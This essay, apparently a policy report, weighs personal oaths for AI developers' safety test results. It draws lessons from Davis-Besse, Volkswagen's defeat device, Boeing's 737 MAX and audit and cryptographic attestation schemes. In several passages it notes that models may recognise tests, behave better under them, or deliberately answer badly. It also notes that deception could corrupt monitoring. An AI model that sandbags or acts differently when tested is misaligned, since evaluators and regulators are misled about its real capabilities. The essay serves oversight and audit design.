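| **2000** | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The company's letter did not distinguish between glimpsing a nozzle and examining it properly, so the last column is open to argument. But the number the company claimed for 2000 was almost twice the number of nozzles that were visible at all.

The company used these claims to argue that it was safe to wait until the planned shutdown. It assumed that no nozzle had leaked by the 1996 inspection, so the earliest possible crack dated from May 1996. It calculated that such a crack would not become dangerous for seven and a half years, well after the shutdown. Even if the calculation was right, the assumption rested on an inspection that had missed part of the lid. A developer's safety case can fail in the same way if it starts from a false test score.

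NRC staff remained doubtful, so on 8 November David Geisen, the plant's manager of design engineering, showed them some of the videos. One staff member later testified that Geisen held the remote control and skipped ahead, and that the viewing left out sections with large deposits. He recalled Geisen saying he wouldn't bother to show the 2000 tape because it was "even worse". Geisen testified that he had shown the whole 1996 tape. The NRC eventually let the plant run until 16 February 2002, 47 days past the original deadline.

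After the shutdown, workers found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Acid had eaten through the carbon steel of the 6.5-inch-thick lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than 0.4 inches thick. The workers found the cavity by chance, when a cracked nozzle moved. Nobody was hurt, but the sworn letters had made an accident more likely by persuading the NRC to let the plant keep running. The NRC's insistence on a shutdown before April may have helped prevent one. The NRC could also have learned the truth in November by watching all the tapes.

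### Who paid for the false letters

FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution, and admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. It had already paid a $5.45 million civil penalty, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). Claims Journal (2008) reports that FirstEnergy also spent $600 million on repairs and replacement power while the plant was closed, about 18 times the two penalties combined. A company that understood the condition of its reactor would have had a strong financial reason to inspect it early, whatever the penalty for lying.

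Prosecutors charged Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook under section 1001, the law against unsworn lies, even though the letters required an oath. A jury convicted Geisen on three counts and acquitted Cook. Geisen's sentence included four months of home confinement, three years' probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). A second jury convicted Siemaszko, who received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine, according to the NRC (2009). Prosecutors charged none of the company's senior executives. The convicted men had supplied and approved the information, while the draft had a vice president vouching for it. An AI law that required only a chief technology officer's oath could have the same result.

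The company also had something like sub-certification, in which the employees who had contributed to or reviewed a letter signed its "green sheet" before it went to the NRC. Goyal testified that he was uncomfortable signing because the first letter exaggerated how thorough the inspections had been, but he eventually signed. The green sheets did not keep the false claims out of the letters, but they recorded who had approved them, including Geisen, who signed the first sheet for both himself and his boss.

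Geisen's case also shows that people can reach different conclusions about what someone knew. He conceded that some of his statements were false but denied knowing it when he made them. At his criminal trial, prosecutors relied heavily on an investigator's notes of an interview in which Geisen said he had watched the inspection videos in August 2001. The trial judge called it a close case but let the conviction stand.

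An NRC licensing board also heard evidence about Geisen, because the agency had barred him from the industry. It gave the investigator's notes no weight because they conflicted with other evidence about what he did that August. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011), a majority found that the agency's staff had not shown he knew the statements were false, even on the lower civil standard of proof. The Commission upheld that decision in August 2010, six weeks after the appeals court had upheld his conviction over essentially the same communications. Prosecutors of an AI officer should expect similar difficulty proving what the officer knew, since these bodies disagreed about Geisen even though they could all examine his emails, signatures and videos.

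The order also says the company promised to pay for Geisen's lawyers unless it decided he had engaged in deliberate misconduct. An AI developer could make a similar promise, which would cover an officer's legal bills but would not protect the officer from a conviction.

After Siemaszko's conviction, defence attorney Billie Pirner Garde warned that nuclear workers would be less willing to raise safety concerns. Siemaszko had tried to get the lid cleaned in 2000 by placing a hold on it before the reactor restarted. Geisen lifted the hold, saying the cleaning would be done, but it wasn't completed. But according to the Justice Department (2008), Siemaszko admitted during an investigation of his whistleblower complaint that he had lied to the NRC. Garde's worry is more justified for engineers who report a problem before anyone signs than for those who help hide it.

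### Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

A car maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model in the United States. The company does much of the testing itself and submits the results in an application, which must also disclose any device that changes how the emission controls work. The company signs the application but does not swear to it under oath, though federal law punishes lies in it.

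Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the laboratory emissions test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, issued on 18 September 2015, the software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls properly during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

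Volkswagen deceived regulators by hiding software in its cars. The cars did pass the laboratory emissions tests, so a company officer could have truthfully sworn to every measurement.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on real roads with portable equipment. The council, a non-profit, had hoped to show diesel cars could be clean. In 2014 the researchers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in the California air regulator's laboratory.

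Volkswagen spent more than a year offering false technical explanations and carried out a recall that did not fix the problem. It confessed in September 2015, once regulators made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. The regulators' power to block sales was therefore crucial. None of the three American state laws on frontier models gives regulators that power on safety grounds.

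Unlike at Davis-Besse, some of those responsible went to prison. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. An American court sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, a manager, to seven years. In May 2025, a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers, two of whom received unsuspended prison sentences. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. He denies wrongdoing, and Germany does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

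The punishments came after people had breathed the exhaust. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States.

Volkswagen's emissions cheating is the closest precedent for frontier AI because some models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. The main difference is that Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, whereas a model may learn to behave better under test without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. Prosecutors could then find a gap between the test and real use as large as Volkswagen's, even though nobody had lied.

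Outsiders could also buy or borrow a Passat and drive it. They can query a publicly released AI model, but they can't see how other customers use it, and they can't query a model that its developer uses only internally.

### Boeing's case ended without a conviction

An aircraft manufacturer applying for approval of a new design must give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a statement certifying that it has complied with the applicable requirements. The statement isn't sworn, but FAA rules forbid fraudulent and intentionally false statements. The agency lets manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf.

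The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

The criminal case concerned what Boeing told the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, a narrower matter than the statement of compliance. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group by concealing that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group had been told. The group therefore left MCAS out of its report, and airlines' pilots did not learn about it from their manuals.

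Prosecutors charged one of those pilots, Mark Forkner, who had written to a colleague after a simulator session in November 2016 that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The word "unknowingly" suggests that his earlier statements had been honest mistakes, but prosecutors argued that he then kept quiet about what he had learned. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes to MCAS and that the government had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours. A duty to correct earlier statements might have made it easier to judge his silence.

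Boeing's 2021 agreement involved $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2024, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025, the department instead agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he criticised the deal for failing to hold Boeing accountable. Relatives of the dead asked a federal appeals court to revive the case.

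Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the many alarms that a faulty sensor could set off at once. An oath would not have fixed this flaw, because someone at Boeing could have relied on the assumption and sincerely sworn that the design was safe. Having a reviewer question the assumption before approval would have been more useful than prosecuting someone afterwards.

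A 2020 report by the House transportation committee found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing was weaker than it appeared. It described cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew of problems but failed to tell the agency. AI auditors paid by developers could face a similar conflict of interest.

### A signature on software security

Computer security is closer to AI in subject, and the US government has already tried a general attestation there. After hackers reached federal agencies through SolarWinds software, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in 2022 to obtain a signed statement from their software suppliers. The final form, released in March 2024, required the signature of the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company. The statement was unsworn, but the form included a warning about section 1001, the federal law against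 false statements.

Signers attested to development practices, such as keeping the systems used to build software separate and checking for known weaknesses. They did not have to claim that the software was secure. A supplier that could not truthfully attest to a practice could instead give the agency a plan for fixing the gap.

Some of the wording was still difficult to test, such as a supplier's attestation that it made a "good-faith effort" to maintain trusted supply chains for its code. Agencies could ask for evidence but did not have to. In January 2025, President Biden ordered a stronger check, under which suppliers would send supporting evidence for a central agency to verify. President Trump removed that requirement in June, so suppliers still had to sign but faced no systematic check.

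In January 2026, OMB memorandum M-26-05 withdrew the general requirement. OMB called the old policy unproven and burdensome, and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also said that a single approach discouraged agencies from tailoring their requirements and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form.

The memorandum is good evidence that a standard form can lose political support, but it does not show that the form failed to improve security. The government never published a comparison of suppliers before and after they signed, and the requirement lasted less than two years after the form was released. There also seems to have been no public prosecution over a false form. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether attestation deters lies.

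### New York checks the certificates

Since 2018, New York's Department of Financial Services has required the banks, insurers and other companies it regulates to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules. The certification isn't made under oath. Since an amendment in November 2023, the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign. They must either certify that the company materially complied during the previous year, or acknowledge that it didn't, identify the rules it broke and give a timetable for fixing the problem. The company must keep the supporting records for five years.

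Examiners can check some of what the rules require, such as multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity, like a code, in addition to a password. National Securities, a brokerage, certified its compliance for 2019 even though it had not fully implemented multi-factor authentication. The department discovered the problem while investigating breaches at the company, which paid $3 million in 2021. EyeMed, a vision insurer, paid $4.5 million in 2022 after an intruder got into an email account whose password was shared by nine employees. The department found that EyeMed's certifications had also been improper.

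The department can sometimes act before a breach. It examined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business, found serious gaps in its controls, and concluded that the company had improperly certified its compliance. Robinhood Crypto paid $30 million in August 2022, though the penalty also covered failures to guard against money laundering.

These penalties show that New York can detect and punish false certifications, but not that certification reduces breaches, because the department has not published a comparison with similar companies that didn't have to certify. Companies paid the penalties, and the department did not have to prove that an executive had knowingly lied. This makes enforcement easier than under a perjury clause but gives the individual signer less to fear.

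DIGIT, New York's office for frontier AI, is part of the same department, so it could use this system of annual signatures, records and examinations.

### What AI testing lacks

Certification was most useful when a claim described something measurable, someone outside the company could check it, and the company kept the records. The table compares the industries with frontier AI under SB 53.

| Subject | Could someone measure it? | Who could check? | What records remained? |
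|---|---|---|---|
| **Davis-Besse's inspections** | Yes, by counting visible nozzles | NRC, though it saw only parts of the videos | Inspection videos, emails and signed green sheets |
| **Volkswagen's emissions** | Yes, against a legal limit | Regulators and anyone with a car and portable equipment | The software and the cars themselves |
| **Boeing's 737 MAX** | Partly; the safety case also relied on assumptions about pilots | FAA, with much of the work delegated to Boeing | Simulator records and messages |
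| **Federal software form** | Partly; "good-faith effort" was vague | Agencies, if they asked for evidence | Evidence an agency requested |
| **New York cybersecurity** | Often, for specific controls | State examiners | Supporting records for five years |
| **Frontier AI under SB 53** | Scores, yes; overall safety, no | Mostly testers the developer invites | Full versions of redacted reports for five years |

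Measurement is the hardest of these to copy. The law limits nitrogen oxide emissions in grams per mile, and Volkswagen could not change that limit, whereas Larch can change its threshold by revising its own policy. A regulator could require a common test, but it would still have to show that the scores were related to the danger.

An outside check is more achievable, since AISI and METR already test some models before release. But the developer usually decides what the testers see and for how long. Davis-Besse shows why this matters, because the NRC was already suspicious and had the right evidence in the room, but a plant manager held the remote control and could choose what its staff saw.

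Retaining records would be relatively easy. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers redacted documents, but not the transcripts and scoring files behind a developer's tests. Larch could publish a summary reporting a score of 12 and later delete the files that showed 35. Davis-Besse's engineers gave the NRC inflated numbers, but investigators could check them by counting the nozzles in the engineers' videos, which still existed.

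## How could anyone check what was sworn?

An oath deters a calculating officer from lying only if the chance of a conviction (*p*) times what she would lose from one (*L*) is greater than what she would gain by lying. Better checking helps by raising *p*.

Suppose Larch's chief technology officer will earn an extra $2 million if the new model ships on time, and it will ship on time only if she reports a score of 12 instead of the true score of 35. A conviction would cost her the equivalent of $40 million. Suppose also that one in ten such lies is discovered and prosecutors win one in five of those cases, so *p* is 1 in 50.

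| Change | Chance of exposure | Chance of conviction once exposed | Cost of a conviction | Expected cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10% | 20% | $40 million | $0.8 million |
| **Sentence doubled** | 10% | 20% | $80 million | $1.6 million |
| **Exposure doubled** | 20% | 20% | $40 million | $1.6 million |
| **Exposure and conviction rate doubled** | 20% | 40% | $40 million | $3.2 million |

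Doubling the chance of exposure deters her as much as doubling the sentence, but either change alone still leaves her $2 million better off if she lies. If auditors double the chance of exposure and better records double the chance of conviction, she no longer gains by lying, even with the original sentence.

The formula is crude. Officers act on the odds they perceive, so an audit they don't know about can't deter them. The terms also affect one another, since a jury may hesitate to convict if the sentence seems too harsh. And the formula covers only deliberate lies. The threat of punishment won't stop an officer from swearing to a wrong score she honestly believes, but an auditor who opens the log file will catch her mistake as readily as a lie.

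Better checking can't make up for a penalty that is too small. Illinois's SB 315 limits the civil penalty for a first violation to $1 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). If Larch earns $50 million by releasing its model a month early, that fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. This is a point in favour of personal liability, which gives the signer something to lose that the company cannot budget for.

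### Four levels of audit

How much an independent auditor finds depends on what she is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. The costs are the paper's loose estimates, and the dates are its projections as of January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they can still miss | When feasible |
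|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| **2, moderate** | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, internal decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026 |
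| **3, high** | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside the models, continuous monitoring, internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| **4, very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

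The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. But it says that audits at these two levels are better at finding honest errors than fraud, and perjury is a kind of fraud. At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. An oath might therefore be most useful alongside a level 1 audit, even though such an audit would seldom expose a false oath.

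A level 2 audit would have a fair chance of catching Larch's officer. Auditors at this level repeat a sample of the company's own tests and are expected to catch companies that report only their favourable results. Suppose Larch reports 40 tests, one of them falsely, and the auditor repeats ten at random. She has a 25% chance of picking the false one. If three are false, her chance of picking at least one is about 59%. A sensible auditor would improve these odds by starting with the tests the release depended on, and the nerve-agent test would be near the top of her list.

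Even a careful audit can mislead if it covers the wrong model or configuration. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against checking a company's safest public product while leaving a riskier internal model unexamined, and against assuming that customers use the configuration that was tested. A developer can loosen a filter or give the model a new tool in an afternoon. The paper therefore calls for each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change.

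### What Illinois will require from 2028

SB 315 is the first American law to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from transparency to verification. The details here come from the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, which predates final passage.

The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and reports, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary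 and a redacted copy.

The section the auditor checks compliance with also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that she has to compare Larch's published score with its log file. An auditor who treats the job as a check on paperwork could confirm that Larch ran the test its framework promised and published a result on time, without checking that the result was 12.

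Annual audits are also slow to catch false scores. One published just after an audit could go uncorrected for most of a year, and by then Larch may have replaced the model.

### Licensed verifiers and California's voluntary scheme

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, though it would cover only compliance with the company's own framework. The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verifier.

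Several details of the second layer would make a false statement harder to sustain:

- The verifier would report at least every six months, and would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the wording first.
- The verifier's lead official would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material.
- If the verifier learned that something the developer had told the government in its response to a report was no longer accurate, it would have seven days to report this.
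- The government could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding.

The seven-day rule would fill a gap in perjury law by requiring the verifier to report new facts even if the officer who signed stayed silent.

The bill's penalties could also grow much faster than Illinois's. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a separate violation. A developer that refused its verifier access for 100 days could owe $100 million.

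California has begun regulating AI auditors before requiring any audits. Governor Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

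SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The bill does give developers one modest reason to take part. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The scheme could also help if California later requires audits, because the state would already know who was qualified to do them. For now, an officer in California who swore to a false score would face no compulsory audit.

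### What government testers can and can't see

A government laboratory can ask the model Larch's questions again, using testers who don't depend on Larch for income and may know classified details about real weapons. If their result is 35, something is wrong with Larch's result of 12.

Chance alone would not explain a large gap between a sworn score and a rerun. On a hundred questions with an average success rate of 12%, the standard error of the score is at most about 3 points, so two honest runs of the same test would rarely differ by more than about 9. A score of 17 on the rerun would therefore be consistent with a sworn score of 12, but a score of 35 would show that the two tests differed in some way or that someone had misreported the first.

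Larch could still say, perhaps correctly, that the government's testers wrote better prompts. A new test shows what the model can do today, but the officer swore to what happened in March. Only the records from March can show whether she lied, and testers with access to a model don't necessarily have access to the company's files.

While federal testing is voluntary, testers can't count on access, because a developer that dislikes the terms can decline or offer an earlier version of the model. A law could require access, as the American AI Security Act would.

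### Engineers who know the real score

The people who ran the test are the most likely to know that the score was 35. An insider can also reveal something an auditor would never think to ask for, such as a second trial the company kept out of its files.

Suppose ten people at Larch know the true score, and each has a 3% chance of reporting the lie. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. If only one person knows, the chance is 3%. In practice, their decisions aren't independent, because people watch one another, and silence can feel normal when the whole team stays silent. But the calculation still supports practices that spread knowledge of a result, such as sub-certification.

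SB 315's engrossed text protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates the Act, so an engineer who reported one, such as a false test score, should be protected. Contracts can't forbid such reports either.

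Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported a problem. The company must show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, but this requirement doesn't cover an officer or director whom a report accuses. Without that exception, an officer who signed a false statement would be among the first to hear about the complaint.

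The definition leaves out some useful witnesses. For example, a systems administrator asked by a manager to delete old transcripts may have no responsibility for safety incidents. She may still have some protection under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. According to BillTrack50, SB 315 also amends that act to bar retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. Neither law can undo the damage to her career if others in this small industry learn that she spoke to the authorities.

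A perjury conviction needs more than one witness's word, so an insider may help investigators most by telling them which file to ask for, provided the file still exists.

### Which records have to survive?

It makes little sense to have someone swear to a claim that nobody can test after two years. Larch would have to keep the items listed below for an investigator to test its officer's statement about the nerve-agent score.

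| Record | What it could settle later |
|---|---|
| **A copy of the tested model** | Whether it is the model Larch released, and whether a rerun gives the same score |
| **The questions, scoring program and threshold in force that day** | How the transcripts led to a score of 12 |
| **Every transcript, including those from abandoned runs** | Whether Larch left out a contrary result |
| **Server logs of all queries to the model during the test period** | Whether there were runs that never reached the test files |
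| **The version and settings of the safeguards** | Whether the score describes the bare model or the finished product |
| **Drafts, review comments and messages to the signer** | What the officer knew when she signed |

Existing rules cover little of this. The Illinois text requires a developer to keep the full audit report for as long as a model is in use, plus five years. The FRONTIER Act would require both the developer and its verifier to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. That is better, but it might not cover tests the verifier never relied on. If the law required Larch to keep every transcript, a missing one would itself be a violation, and prosecutors would not have to prove what it had contained.

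Larch could keep its transcripts and still edit them later. To make edits detectable, it could send the state a hash of the transcripts on the day of the test. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters even one letter. The state can't learn anything about nerve agents from it. If an investigator asks for the transcripts three years later, she can calculate their hash again. If it doesn't match the one Larch sent, the transcripts have changed.

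A hash can't reveal a run that Larch never recorded. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes detecting hidden activity through compute accounting, in which auditors compare a company's total computing power with the uses it has declared. That could expose a large secret training run. But a test of a hundred questions uses so little computing power that nobody would notice it missing from the total, so server logs are a much better place to look for a hidden test.

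A complete archive would also be a security risk, because it would contain the model's best answers about nerve agents, which a thief would want. Larch would have to encrypt the archive and let very few people open it, so fewer people could notice if part of it disappeared.

### Letting the hardware sign

Computer scientists have a way to prove a test result without trusting the company that reports it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that relies on a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed area of a computer, also called an enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. For Larch it would work as follows:

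1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and the scoring program.
2. The enclave starts up and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement showing which software the enclave has loaded and which public key belongs to it. It signs with a secret key that nobody can extract.
3. Larch and the auditor each check this signature. Larch then encrypts its model so that only the enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the test. Neither sees the other's secrets.
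4. The enclave decrypts both, calculates hashes of the model, the scoring program and the questions, and runs the test in a sandbox.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties those three hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log, and stops if it doesn't.

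After step 5, Larch's officer can't change a 35 to a 12, because the signed result is already public. Step 6 prevents Larch from testing a weaker model and selling a stronger one, but only for customers whose model runs in an enclave. Larch could still use a different version internally on ordinary machines.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud servers and tested it on a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the enclave's memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary hardware.

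| | Enclave | Same number of ordinary processor cores | Graphics processor (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost per 100,000 tokens** | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| **Tokens per second** | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| **Accuracy on the knowledge benchmark** | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as the same processor cores without it, and about 48 times as much as a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the ordinary cores relative to the GPU. The GPU ran the uncompressed model, which explains at least part of its higher accuracy.

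Whether this is practical depends on the test. If each of Larch's hundred questions took 1,000 tokens, the whole test would cost $5.80 and take about 15 hours, compared with 12 cents and eight minutes on the GPU. That would be a small burden for any developer. But AISI's hacking tests allow up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt. At the prototype's speed, one attempt could take more than a year and a half, and the prototype reached that speed with a model far smaller than any frontier model.

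This overhead should fall. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to reduce it to about five times. But they wrote in 2025 that such enclaves could not yet run a model across several GPUs, as the largest models require. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried a related system on GPU enclaves with Anthropic and AISI, but *Frontier AI Auditing* says the trials had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

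Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would make a forged result less likely, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test questions.

### A genuine result from a bad test

Cryptographic attestation proves that a particular model, given a particular test, produced a particular result, but not that the test was any good. If Larch's auditor loads a quiz from a school chemistry textbook, the chip will sign the result just as it would sign a result from the best test of weapons knowledge.

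Secrecy makes this harder to notice. The protocol hides the questions so that Larch can't train its model on them. But the public sees only a hash and a number, and can't tell from the hash whether the questions were hard. People have to trust the regulator who approved the questions, and she has to be competent to judge them.

The enclave also can't detect whether the model did its best. If a model recognises the test and deliberately answers badly, the signature on its low score is still valid. The signature doesn't show that the testers tried more than one way of asking, either.

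Someone therefore still has to judge the test, and some routes make that easier to do well than others. The routes also differ in what evidence they provide of the officer's knowledge, which a prosecutor needs to prove perjury.

| Route | Could it expose a false score? | Could it expose a poor test? | Could it show what the officer knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliance audit, as in Illinois** | Yes, if the auditor compares the score with the logs | Only if the framework promised a better one | Sometimes, from internal documents |
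| **Licensed verifier, as in the FRONTIER Act** | Yes | Yes, though experts may disagree | Sometimes |
| **Government testing** | It can raise strong suspicion | Yes, by running a better test | No |
| **Insiders** | Yes, with records to support them | Often | Yes, if they told her |
| **Company records** | Yes | Often, if they show how much effort testers made | Yes, through messages and drafts |
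| **Cryptographic attestation** | It prevents one | No | No |

Where cryptographic attestation works, an officer's oath about the score is almost redundant. She could still swear to facts the chip can't verify, for example that no other version of the test Larch ran gave a worse result.

### Can a developer's own auditor be trusted?

All the audit schemes described here let developers pay their own auditors. SB 315, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act each forbid payments that depend on the audit's findings, and Illinois also bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. Auditors still have a reason to avoid offending a developer that might hire them again, especially when they have few other possible clients.

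Defenders can reply that companies also pay their financial auditors, and that an auditor's business depends on people believing her. But reputation is a weaker safeguard in a new field, where few auditors have one to lose yet. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would face a more direct threat, since they could lose their licence if the models they approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since no small auditing firm could pay for a disaster with thousands of victims. However, it leaves careless verifiers with little to fear except losing their licence.

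*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods before people move between auditors and developers, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and, from level 3, payment from a source other than the audited company. A state could arrange such payment fairly easily. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and it could collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors itself.

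Skilled auditors are scarce, too, because developers compete for the same people who understand frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have foreseen this, because the duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the government had licensed one able to take on a client. The shortage is less serious than it sounds because there are only about a dozen companies to audit, and a level 2 audit of each would cost very roughly $12 million a year in total. Much of the checking that matters for an oath also needs no special knowledge of AI, since any careful person can see whether a log file records 12 or 35.

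Confidentiality is a harder problem. Developers have good reasons to protect their models and their weapons tests, and SB 315 lets them require auditors to work on company premises without copying documents or taking notes. An auditor under those rules could see the 35 and report it, but she would have no copy or notes to show a prosecutor. If Larch then deleted the file, the prosecutor would have to weigh her memory against the officer's word.

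The FRONTIER Act handles this better for the largest developers. It would allow only security rules that are "narrowly tailored", require the verifier to disclose any material limit on what it could see, and give the Commerce Department and the Attorney General access to the full report and the materials behind it. The Illinois text entitles even the state's Attorney General only to a redacted report, and seeing the rest would take another legal power, such as a subpoena. Illinois could keep its security rules and still fix most of the problem by letting the auditor, before she leaves the building, send the state a hash of every file she relies on.

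## What are the strongest arguments for and against requiring an oath?

The best argument for an oath is that an officer who risks prosecution for a false statement will want to find out what her company's tests showed. The best argument against it is that the same risk also gives her a reason to want less testing and fewer written records. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether the law lets the company skip tests. Mandatory testing faces separate objections, such as delay and political misuse, but these mostly concern the government's power to block a release, which an oath doesn't require.

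### One person who has to answer

Dozens of people contribute to a system card, so if it is false, each can blame another. An officer who had to swear to the test results could go to prison for lying, and the company could not take on that penalty for her as it could a fine. If personal risk makes people more careful about what they state, an oath should make the results more reliable. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint that proposes adapting the accounting law's certifications, audits and internal controls to AI, supports personal certification. It argues that AI companies report on their own safety without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation.

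The complaint is overstated because federal prosecutors can already charge an individual who lies to the government. A law can also require companies to name a responsible person without requiring an oath. Under Anthropic's proposal for federal rules, each company's framework would identify the officer primarily responsible for it, and before releasing a model, the company would have to confirm that it had implemented the framework. Investigators would then know whom to question first, and an oath would add the threat of prison.

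### Questions before the signature

One argument for an oath is that an officer who could go to prison over a false score has a reason to ask for the test logs. Her staff then have to answer her, so bad results reach someone who can stop the release. This could work even if prosecutors never won a case, which makes it a better argument than deterrence alone. At HealthSouth, the prospect of certifying the accounts led senior officers to confront their chief executive, although the finance chief signed anyway.

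A sceptic would reply that the questions soon become routine. Larch's lawyers could write a checklist, each department could tick its boxes, and the chief technology officer could sign without opening a file. Signing an unsworn statement would also prompt many of the same questions.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, as long as the officer signs before release. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 let companies delay the signature until 30 days after a model went into wide use, too late for an unwelcome answer to delay the launch.

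### Little cost to the honest, or to the state

Perjury law punishes only knowing lies, so an oath should place little burden on an honest officer, even if her model turns out badly. The tests may not be new work either. In 2024, a California Assembly committee wrote that the risk assessments in SB 1047 broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow.

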